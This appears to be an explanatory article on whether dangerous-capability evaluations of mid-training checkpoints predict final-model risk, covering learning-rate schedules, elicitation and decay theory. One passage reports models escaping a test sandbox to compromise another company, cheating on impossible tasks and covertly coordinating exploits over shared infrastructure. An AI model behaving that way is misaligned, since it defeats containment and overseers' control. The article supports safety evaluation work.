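# Validity of dangerous-capability evaluations on intermediate training checkpoints

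## What training checkpoints are and why they are tested

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from one point in training. Developers of large language models save hundreds of checkpoints in a run, mostly so that they can return to an earlier one if something breaks. Some developers also test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These tests give earlier warning than tests of the finished model, but a checkpoint may score lower simply because its training is incomplete.

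### Pretraining, loss and the learning rate

Training begins with pretraining, a long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average error of those predictions. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

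where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the correct token typically received a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. At 1.9 nats the figure is about 15%.

After each batch of text the training program computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights $\theta$ a little the other way:

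$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

The factor $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. Real runs use more elaborate rules that smooth the gradient over many steps, but the learning rate still scales the updates. A high rate lets the weights move far but keeps them fluctuating, while a low rate lets them settle, so developers change the rate during the run according to a learning-rate schedule. Lowering it towards zero near the end is called decay, annealing or cooldown. Kotha and Liang observe in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) that loss falls much faster during decay than in the rest of training, and developers exploit this by saving valuable data for the decay phase.

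### One run from start to finish

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, describes a whole training run for an open model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for any one token. During warmup, the first 200 billion tokens, the learning rate climbed to its peak of $2.5\times10^{-4}$. It stayed there until about 15 trillion tokens, while the model trained on a mixture of data that NVIDIA had chosen for breadth. NVIDIA followed progress using checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart, or about 600 checkpoints by that point.

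NVIDIA went back to earlier checkpoints twice to fix problems in training. At around 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to climb. The engineers traced the trouble to a change that had reduced the numerical precision of some gradient sums, so they returned to an earlier checkpoint and undid the change. At around 16 trillion tokens the loss climbed again, and they never found the cause. Going back to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and starting decay at once kept the run stable, so they cut the planned length to 20 trillion tokens. Anyone who had tested a checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens to learn about the finished model would have been making estimates for a training plan that later changed.

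The learning rate fell a hundredfold during decay, which covered the last 5 trillion tokens. When decay began, the data switched to a mixture that favoured quality, and the share of filtered and synthetic web text fell from about 49% of tokens to about 38%. This mixture is called the final data mixture, or midtraining data. The model then learned to handle long documents from a further 33 billion tokens, mostly in sequences about a million tokens long.

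The last stage, post-training, turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant or agent. NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on worked examples, including about 370,000 conversations in which an AI agent operates a computer terminal. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and trained the model to imitate more than ten specialised versions of itself. The final model is the result of all these stages. A raw checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, tested as saved, has been through neither decay nor post-training.

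### The cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

NVIDIA could shorten its run because of the schedule it had chosen. For years the usual choice was a different one, the cosine schedule. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed it in *SGDR* (2016) as a series of descents with a jump back up after each; language-model developers kept a single descent. Let $N$ be the total number of steps, $N_w$ the number of warmup steps, and $\eta_{\max}$ and $\eta_{\min}$ the highest and lowest rates. After warmup, in the form that Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give,

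$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-N_w)}{N-N_w}\right).$$

The learning rate at every step depends on $N$, so the developer has to fix the length of the run before it starts. A wrong guess makes the model perform worse. Hu, Tu and colleagues, in *MiniCPM* (2024), trained a model with 36 million weights and compared cosine curves of several lengths at four stopping points. The lowest loss always came from the curve that ended when training did. Resuming training after the curve has ended also gives worse results than planning the right length from the beginning, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025).

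Hu and colleagues gave the alternative its present name, warmup-stable-decay (WSD). With $N_d$ decay steps, it is

$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,t/N_w & t<N_w\\[2pt] \eta_{\max} & N_w\le t\le N-N_d\\[2pt] \eta_{\max}\,f\!\left(\dfrac{t-(N-N_d)}{N_d}\right) & t>N-N_d\end{cases}$$

where $f$ falls from 1 towards 0. It can be a straight line, $f(x)=1-x$, or $f(x)=1-\sqrt{x}$, which drops faster at first and which Hägele and colleagues found slightly better in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024). Here $N$ only marks where decay begins, and the developer can put off that decision until late in the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical values of 1–5% of steps for warmup and the last 10–20% for decay, so NVIDIA's 25% was on the long side.

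The table shows the learning rate as a percentage of its peak, calculated from the formulas with a warmup of 1% of the run.

| Schedule | 10% of run | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, falling to 10% of peak | 98 | 56 | 12 | 10 |
| WSD, straight-line decay to zero over the last 20% | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| WSD as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, square-root decay to 1% of peak over the last 25% | 100 | 100 | 23 | 1 |

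The two schedules produce models with nearly the same final performance. Hägele and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens and measured average scores of 46.26 with cosine and 46.23 with WSD on general benchmarks. The intermediate checkpoints differ more. Halfway through training, the learning rate has fallen by nearly half in a cosine run but hasn't begun to fall in a WSD run, so the WSD checkpoint has yet to gain any of the benefit of decay. Hägele and colleagues point out that a cosine checkpoint also understates how good the model could be at that token count.

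A tester therefore needs to know which schedule produced a checkpoint, and current practice is mixed. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that recent mainstream projects use WSD, with stable phases that often last weeks or months. But Watts and colleagues treat cosine as the standard schedule used to train the open models OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Llama 3.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

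A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable severe harm, for example in biology, cyberattack or autonomous AI research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. The company decides at what level of capability misuse could occur, builds a suite of tasks to represent that capability, and chooses a score on the suite to mark that level. A model that scores lower probably lacks the capability, so the company can argue that the model needs no special safeguards.

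Automated question sets take the fewest resources to run. One, WMDP, covers knowledge relevant to misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, estimates that comparing a new model with an older one on mostly automated benchmarks takes days. Agent tasks require more because the model gets tools and has to accomplish something, such as breaking into a practice computer system or solving a research-engineering problem. In human studies, researchers give people a task with and without the model's help and measure the difference.

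Results can differ a good deal between kinds of evaluation. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants and mid-2025 models found that the models had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multi-stage work, so success at writing a protocol was a poor guide to success at carrying it out.

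The most realistic evidence is also the slowest to collect. The Forum allows a few days to a couple of weeks for targeted tests of a model near a threshold, and describes full attack simulations as extremely resource-intensive. A developer can repeat a question set on dozens of checkpoints, but can hardly do the same with a human study. Public research on checkpoints mostly measures loss and performance on general benchmarks, as the schedule comparisons above do. Applying those results to dangerous capabilities requires further justification, because a model's knowledge of school subjects and its skill at intrusion may not improve together.

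A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The Forum recommends testing versions with fewer built-in refusals, sometimes with extra training in the capability of concern, since a determined attacker could make the same changes. The amount of text a model may produce also affects its score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared task length with the fewest tokens any observed agent needed, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the agent look weaker than it is.

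Elicitation is even harder with raw checkpoints. A model fresh from pretraining may respond to an exam question by writing another exam question. The Forum therefore warns that testers may learn little from benchmarking an early-stage model before fine-tuning. When such a model fails, testers have to determine whether it lacks the ability being tested or has not learned to answer questions.

### Effective compute

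Developers also need a scale for comparing unfinished and finished models. The simplest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Hu and colleagues approximate it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By this formula, counting only active weights, Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining on 20 trillion tokens used about $6.6\times10^{24}$ operations, with half of them completed by the midpoint.

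Raw operation counts become misleading when methods improve because, as the research group Epoch AI notes, better software reaches the same capability with less compute. Effective compute corrects for this by adjusting training compute for better algorithms and data. If a new recipe needs only a third of the operations to reach a given capability, each of its operations counts as three on the old recipe's scale. Some developers use such a scale to decide when to run the next round of tests. However, if testers simply multiply operations by a fixed factor, a checkpoint taken at full learning rate and a model whose learning rate has fully decayed can have the same effective compute and still perform differently.

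### Reasons to test before training ends

Many safety policies focus on tests before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that this approach suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but suits powerful AI badly. Someone can steal a model's weights long before launch. A company can withdraw a model from public service, but the stored weights remain worth stealing even if training stops.

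Companies also use models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that this commonly lasts weeks or months, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on Anthropic's internal platform, with Claude models leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. Taken alone, internal use is a reason to have test results before it begins, but only a weak reason to test halfway through pretraining.

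A stronger reason to test earlier is that models may cause harm before release, even while still in training. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Musheno cites a timeline in which, weeks earlier, models still in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their channel for coordinating. Musheno's account is second-hand.

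Early warning also gives developers time to prepare. Shah and colleagues want developers to forecast when a model will cross a threshold and build safeguards to match. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, Anthropic promised prompt interim measures if safeguards were late. A developer that learns of a problem during training can tighten security for the rest of the run, restrict access or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements such policies share. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next capability level. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

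The urgency of testing depends on the threat. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access to the model, so the Frontier Model Forum thinks tests for it can wait until closer to release. It sees more need for early attention when a model might act on its own or deceive its testers, or when a sophisticated adversary might steal the weights.

All of these reasons assume that testing an unfinished model is informative, which the Forum treats with caution. Some developers are trying to evaluate checkpoints near the end of training and then use automated metrics to confirm that little has changed since, but the Forum calls these techniques "not yet reliable". Even loss is hard to compare between unfinished and finished runs. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) explains that a formula fitted to the final losses of complete runs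 gives biased results at intermediate steps, because the learning rate has not yet decayed far enough. If a checkpoint scores well below the danger line on a test of, say, virology or intrusion, it is unclear whether that score is evidence about the finished model.

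## Deciding what a mid-training score is meant to show

The same low score can be good evidence for one decision and nearly useless for another. A developer might use it to support a claim about what the saved weights can do now, what someone could get them to do with a little more training, or what the final model will do. A raw checkpoint's score directly supports only the first claim.

### Three claims and the decisions that rest on them

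Suppose a checkpoint halfway through pretraining solves 20% of a set of practice intrusions, and the company has decided that a model solving 50% needs extra safeguards. The company wants to let some of its researchers use the checkpoint. If they will run exactly these weights, with tools no better than the testers had, the 20% score applies to the model they will be using, even though training is unfinished. If the company first fine-tunes the checkpoint into a coding assistant, it has to test the assistant.

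Even this modest claim requires decent elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully demonstrating it). It cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A raw checkpoint that continues the text of an exam instead of answering it has not "tried" in this sense, so its low score doesn't show whether it has the capability.

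Theft raises a different problem, because a thief can change the weights. OpenAI faced a similar problem before it publicly released the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, using reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology and hacking exercises for cybersecurity. The resulting model still scored below o3 on dangerous-capability evaluations, and o3 was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. But gpt-oss had finished its training. Someone who stole a checkpoint from the stable phase could also lower the learning rate and get some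 of the gain that the developer had planned for the end of training.

A little further training can greatly raise an unfinished model's score. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, and about 18% after reinforcement learning. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and direct reinforcement learning was less effective on competition problems. The model is tiny and the test harmless, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about cyberattack capability. Still, a developer deciding how to guard those weights would have learned very little from the 2% score, because a thief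 could train the model further. A test for that decision has to include further training, on a budget that matches that of the thieves the developer is worried about.

Whether to continue the run depends on what the final model will be able to do, so for this decision the 20% is only the starting point for a forecast. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that such forecasts can be reliable at all. Their 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, points out that the usual method is to look for milder "precursor" abilities, on the assumption that they appear well before the dangerous ones. But the two might appear together, or the gap might be shorter than the interval between tests. The Frontier Model Forum is less categorical but also calls extrapolation from early training snapshots challenging.

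### What makes up the understatement

The understatement is how far a checkpoint's score lies below the score of the model it is meant to stand for. When that model is the final one, there are five contributions:

- **Decay.** The learning rate has yet to fall.
- **Final data mixture.** The model has yet to see it.
- **Remaining tokens.** Ordinary pretraining has further to go.
- **Post-training.** The model is not yet an assistant or agent.
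- **Weak elicitation.** The testers' prompts and tools bring out less than the weights can already do.

Weak elicitation differs from the other causes of a low score because better testing can recover the missing points without any training. It undermines all three claims, including the one about the present. The other causes take further training to fix, so if the checkpoint is stolen, they matter only to the extent that the thief could do that training. Many groups could run a short decay and some fine-tuning but could never afford to train on another 10 trillion tokens.

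On agent tasks, post-training can account for nearly the whole score. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) tested six models that had completed pretraining but not post-training on SWE-bench Verified, a general coding benchmark in which an agent repairs reported faults in real software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.0% before post-training and 80.6% after it. Four of the other five models also scored zero before post-training. Part of that gap is due to weak elicitation, because untuned models often cannot write valid tool commands. The researchers also replayed a successful agent's work up to the step that fixed the fault and let untuned models take over from there. With 32 attempts per task, the best pass rate was 83.7%. Handing over most of a solution makes the task far easier, but the results still show that a model can score zero and have considerable coding ability.

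### Why the parts may not add up

It is tempting to measure each contribution separately and sum them. Write $S(A)$ for the score of the checkpoint once it has received the set $A$ of missing ingredients. The true understatement is $S(\text{all})-S(\varnothing)$, whereas the sum of separate measurements is

$$\sum_i \big[S(\{i\})-S(\varnothing)\big].$$

The two are sure to agree only if each ingredient adds the same amount whatever else the model has received. There is evidence that an ingredient can add more or less depending on the others.

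Ingredients can overlap. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) gave one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models 280 billion tokens of midtraining, mostly software-engineering data with some records of agents at work. They then fine-tuned both this model and a copy without midtraining for either 33 billion or 100 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on DeepSWE, a general benchmark of long coding tasks.

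| | Short fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| With midtraining | 12.4 | 15.7 |

From a starting score of 6.4, midtraining alone adds 6.0 points and the longer fine-tuning alone adds 5.3, so using both would give 17.7 if the gains simply added up. The measured score was 15.7. One explanation is that midtraining and fine-tuning partly teach the same things. But each figure comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

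Learning-rate decay can improve a model's scores before fine-tuning but lower them afterward. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion weights under several schedules, including one that never lowered the learning rate. After pretraining, the undecayed model was 0.8 points behind the best decayed one on an average of general benchmarks. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was 1.1 points ahead. The two averages cover different tests, so the reversal matters more than the exact gap. The researchers argue that decay leaves the weights in a sharper valley of the loss, where changes from fine-tuning do more damage. If that is right, a thief who fine-tunes an undecayed checkpoint may be at no disadvantage.

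Pretraining data can also increase the gain from post-training. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pretraining, reinforcement learning improved performance on competition problems substantially more than it had without them. Making the model four times bigger did not have that effect. The extra data was spread throughout pretraining rather than added late, but in either case the gain from post-training depends on the data the model has already been trained on, so a gain measured on one checkpoint may not carry over to a later one.

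### Whether a checkpoint score is a lower bound

A checkpoint's score is a lower bound on the final model's capability if the checkpoint is at least as capable as its score suggests and the final model is at least as capable as the checkpoint. The argument for the second condition is that training adds ability, so the final model can do whatever the checkpoint can.

A high score can reliably show that a model has an ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that success at a task proves the ability to do it, while failure proves little, because testers have no principled way of knowing that they have brought out everything a model can do. Their best example is a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. Another team gave the model better supporting software without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on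 the first attempt and 100% with several. A success can also mislead if the test questions leaked into the training data or a lucky run was not repeated, but a tester can check for both.

Crossing the threshold midway through training can be much stronger evidence about the final model than staying below it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of runs like this one end in a dangerous model. Of those, 30% already cross the threshold at the halfway test, compared with 2% of the runs that end safely. Crossing then multiplies the odds of a dangerous final model by $0.30/0.02=15$, which raises the probability from 20% to 79%. Staying below multiplies the odds by $0.70/0.98\approx0.71$ and lowers the probability only to 15%. A developer should therefore act on an early crossing but can learn almost nothing about the final model from a low score. For this reason, *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a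 large safety margin before anyone argues from low scores that a model is incapable of harm.

Inferring the final model's abilities from a checkpoint is less reliable, because some abilities decline late in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, shows the 32-billion-parameter model's average on general mathematics benchmarks dropping from 69.7 to 61.4 in the last stage before post-training. More pretraining can also produce a worse assistant. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that a small model fine-tuned after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did over 2% worse on several general benchmarks than the same model fine-tuned after 2.3 trillion.

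Repeated attempts complicate the bound further. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes how post-training can leave a model gaining less from extra attempts than the pretrained model did. An attacker who can easily retry, for instance while searching for a working exploit, might then find the older weights nearly as useful as the finished model. The effect seems to depend on the post-training method. Bansal and colleagues saw it when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on worked solutions, but reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint improved results at both 1 and 32 attempts.

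Despite these declines, a developer should act when an intermediate checkpoint crosses a capability threshold. Even if the final model turns out weaker, staff can still run that checkpoint and a thief can steal it. The crossing is also a strong but not conclusive reason to expect that the final model will cross the threshold too.

### Comparing models at the same stage

A comparison can cancel much of the understatement. The Frontier Model Forum lists testing models "at comparable stages of development" among its good practices for judging a new model against an older one, and a little algebra explains why. Let $F$ be a model's final score, $U$ the understatement at some checkpoint and $C=F-U$ the checkpoint's score. Comparing the new model's checkpoint with the old model's checkpoint from the same stage gives

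$$C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}}=(F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{old}})-(U_{\text{new}}-U_{\text{old}}).$$

If the two understatements are similar, the last bracket is close to zero and the difference between checkpoints approximates the difference between final models. Comparing the new checkpoint with the finished old model, or with a fixed threshold $\tau$, leaves the whole understatement in place:

$$C_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{old}}=(F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{old}})-U_{\text{new}},\qquad C_{\text{new}}-\tau=(F_{\text{new}}-\tau)-U_{\text{new}}.$$

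Suppose the old model scored 30 at its midpoint and 50 when finished, and the new one scores 45 at its midpoint. The new model looks 5 points weaker than the finished old model, but it is 15 points stronger than the old model was at the same stage. If it also gains 20 points by the end of training, it will finish at 65. With a safety threshold of 55, the midpoint score would fall below the limit even though the finished model would exceed it. Comparing the new model's midpoint score with the old model's final score would be a serious mistake, because the Forum accepts that a developer can clear a new model by showing that it is less capable than one already judged safe.

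The cancellation works only when the runs are alike. For example, a cosine run and a WSD run have different amounts of learning-rate decay left at their midpoints. A developer that has overhauled its post-training since the old model should expect a different $U$. The developer also needs to have kept the old checkpoints, and testers have to run them with the same prompts and tools.

Scores on agent tasks are hard to compare even when the runs match, because many models score zero before post-training. When Yu and colleagues tested six untuned models on SWE-bench, only one of Alibaba's Qwen models solved anything, scoring 20.2%. Anyone comparing the six at that stage would have judged it the strongest, but it ranked fourth after post-training. The researchers suspect that it was simply more familiar with the format of agent tasks.

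Giving both checkpoints the same short fine-tuning before the test partly addresses this problem. Singhal and colleagues did this after finding that measurements on untuned models did not reliably track results after post-training. In an early experiment on a smaller Nemotron model, midtraining added 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified after short fine-tuning and 3.8 after full fine-tuning. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, the gains were 8.2 and 3.7 points. On Terminal-Bench, a noisier test of command-line work, midtraining lowered the score by 2 points after short fine-tuning but raised it by 2 after full fine-tuning. Short fine-tuning therefore showed the correct direction of the effect on two of these three general coding benchmarks, but not the correct size on any of them.

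## Estimating how much learning-rate decay adds

Of the reasons an intermediate checkpoint understates the final model's capabilities, missing learning-rate decay is the easiest to isolate. Researchers can take a checkpoint from the stable phase, continue training it with a decaying learning rate, and compare the result with a run that kept the rate constant on the same data. The public comparisons measure loss or general benchmarks rather than dangerous capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence of how much decay adds to virology or intrusion skills.

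### Why loss stays high and then drops

During the stable phase of a WSD run, loss falls slowly and stays above that of a comparable cosine run. Once decay starts, loss drops steeply and often ends below that of the cosine run. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. Each position in the landscape is a setting of the model's weights, and its height is the loss. The valley has steep walls, and a river runs gently downhill along its floor.

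Each update uses the gradient from one batch of text, which differs by some random error from the gradient over all text. At a high learning rate, these errors keep pushing the weights up the valley walls and the slope keeps bringing them back down, so they never settle. Meanwhile, the slope along the river pushes the same way at every step, so the weights also move downstream, and they move faster when the learning rate is higher. The measured loss is the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it. Moving downstream lowers the river's height, but the height above the river stays roughly constant while the learning rate is constant. When the learning rate falls, the errors push the weights less far up the walls, and the weights sink towards the river.

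On this account, the model had already made much of the progress that appears during decay. Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a model with 124 million weights. They saved checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens of a constant-rate run and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite walls of the valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss along the line fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

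*MiniCPM* provides some independent support. In its model with 2.4 billion weights, the size of the largest updates followed the learning rate, so the loss fell fastest while the weights were moving least. In a smaller model, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions once decay began, which is consistent with the weights no longer bouncing. The 1.2-billion-weight model's loss also dropped when the developers enlarged the batch during the stable phase. A larger batch averages out more of the random error, so it should act much like a lower learning rate. Testers who compare checkpoints before and after such a change may mistake this effect for faster learning.

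Wen and colleagues also suggest what the walls and river consist of. They built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and proved that the steepness of the loss for a city, at the best setting of the weights, equals

$$U = 1-\sum_j P_j^2,$$

where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. A city where 95% of people share one name and 5% share another has $U=0.095$. With ten equally common names, $U=0.9$. Predictable continuations, such as facts, therefore lie along the river, and ambiguous ones form the walls. If real text behaves this way, a missing decay should lower scores on knowledge questions less than the change in loss suggests, which would matter for a test like WMDP. But the evidence for that comes from a toy language.

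### A simple model of the excess loss

The smallest version of the valley has two dimensions. Let $x$ be the distance from the river, $y$ the distance travelled downstream and $\gamma$ the steepness of the walls:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x^2-y.$$

With learning rate $\eta$ and a random error $\varepsilon_t$ of variance $\sigma^2$ across the valley, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\gamma)\,x_t+\eta\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta.$$

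Write $V$ for the average of $x^2$. Each step multiplies it by $(1-\eta\gamma)^2$ and adds $\eta^2\sigma^2$. It stops changing when the two effects balance, which gives

$$V=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\gamma(2-\eta\gamma)},\qquad \text{excess loss}=\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma V=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta\gamma)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

when $\eta\gamma$ is small. The steepness has almost vanished from the answer, because steeper walls keep the weights closer to the river but make each unit of distance cost more. What remains is proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate eventually halves the excess. Wen and colleagues prove a general result of the same form for $d$ weights, $(d-1)\eta\sigma^2/2$. Its constant is twice that of the direct calculation, but the proportionality is the same.

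Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss only if the model then takes further training steps. Setting the rate to zero at once would freeze the weights before they could reach a lower loss. At any given rate, the weights settle quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly in directions where it curves gently, so a decay can be too short to achieve the full reduction in loss.

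Decay also slows progress along the river, because smaller steps cover less distance. Suppose the excess loss is 0.08 nats and the river drops by 0.01 nats for every tenth of the run at the full learning rate. A linear decay over the last 20% of the run covers only half the distance that a constant rate would. The loss falls by 0.09 during the decay, with 0.08 from removing the excess and 0.01 from progress along the river. A run of the same length without decay would have made 0.02 of progress, so the decayed model's loss is only 0.07 lower. Testers who treat the 0.09 as the effect of decay and then add a separate allowance for the remaining tokens will count some of the progress twice.

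### Where the theory is weaker

The proofs for noisy training assume that the river is straight and that the random errors act only across it. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the result holds more generally.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how well a quadratic describes real training. They trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens, using a cosine schedule, and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they trained on a quadratic approximation of the loss for another tenth of the run and compared the result with the original run. At a batch size of 64, the approximation from the halfway checkpoint failed almost immediately. The approximation from the 80% checkpoint predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the next 5.2% of the run, and the one from the 90% checkpoint did so for the next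 8.4%. A quadratic therefore describes late training reasonably well, but a developer could not fit one at the midpoint and use it to calculate the final loss.

Meterez and colleagues also found that training operates close to the edge of instability, where a somewhat higher learning rate or smaller batch would make the quadratic approximation diverge. In the simple model, the denominator $2-\eta\gamma$ approaches zero at this edge, as $\eta\gamma$ approaches 2. Excess loss in the steepest directions would then rise faster than the learning rate, so the first part of a decay would remove more than its proportional share of that loss.

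In another theory, the excess loss isn't proportional to the learning rate. Developers mostly train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update, and theorists often approximate it with signSGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of signSGD in Linear Regression*, show that in their model the noise part of the loss grows with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate would leave a quarter of the excess instead of half. Like Wen and colleagues, they find that the excess doesn't fade with more steps at a constant rate. But their model is linear and its labels contain no random noise, whereas text is partly unpredictable however good the model. The square law is therefore best treated as an alternative to try when estimating how much of the gain from decay a partly decayed checkpoint already shows.

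### Measurements on unchanged data

*MiniCPM* includes a clean comparison of late learning-rate decay with a cosine schedule, using a model with 36 million weights. The developers took stable-phase checkpoints at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per weight and decayed each over several lengths. The loss quickly fell to or below that of a cosine run of the same length. Spending 10% of the tokens on decay was enough to get the best result, while 2.5% was too little. The developers could also return to a pre-decay checkpoint, continue training at the high rate and decay later, again matching cosine.

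Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, gives actual losses for a model with 70 million weights. All five runs lasted 9,000 iterations.

| Schedule | Final training loss | Change from no decay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant after warmup | 3.188 | |
| Decay over last 10% | 3.234 | +0.046 |
| Decay over last 20% | 3.125 | −0.063 |
| Decay over last 30% | 3.172 | −0.016 |
| Cosine | 3.125 | −0.063 |

The 20% decay lowered the loss by 0.063 nats, which raises the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6.5% in relative terms. The 10% decay made the model worse than no decay. Noise is a likelier explanation than Grigorev's suggestion that a short decay leaves the model undertrained, which can't explain why the model did worse than one with no decay. An unlucky starting point could also be responsible, since Wen and colleagues found that results hardly depend on the exact share as long as it is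 near 10% and the decay doesn't begin just after a chance spike in the loss.

There are other reasons to distrust the exact figure. Grigorev reports no repeat runs, and every loss in the table is a multiple of 1/64 to within rounding. That is the spacing between neighbouring values from 2 to 4 in bfloat16, the number format used for training, so the losses may have been rounded before they were recorded. Rounding alone would allow a true drop anywhere between 0.047 and 0.078. Grigorev also gives losses of 3.247 and 3.297 in separate comparisons for what appears to be the same baseline, a gap nearly as large as the effect of decay. The table is good evidence that decay can lower the loss by several hundredths of a nat, but it doesn't reliably show which decay length is best.

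In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) tested decay lengths on a smaller trial model before training their main Japanese models. In runs of 100,000 steps, a decay of 20,000 steps was enough to beat a cosine schedule on loss. In runs of 500,000 steps, long decays beat cosine on loss and general benchmarks, and performance kept improving up to the longest decay they tried. Decay length mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at the usual cosine minimum.

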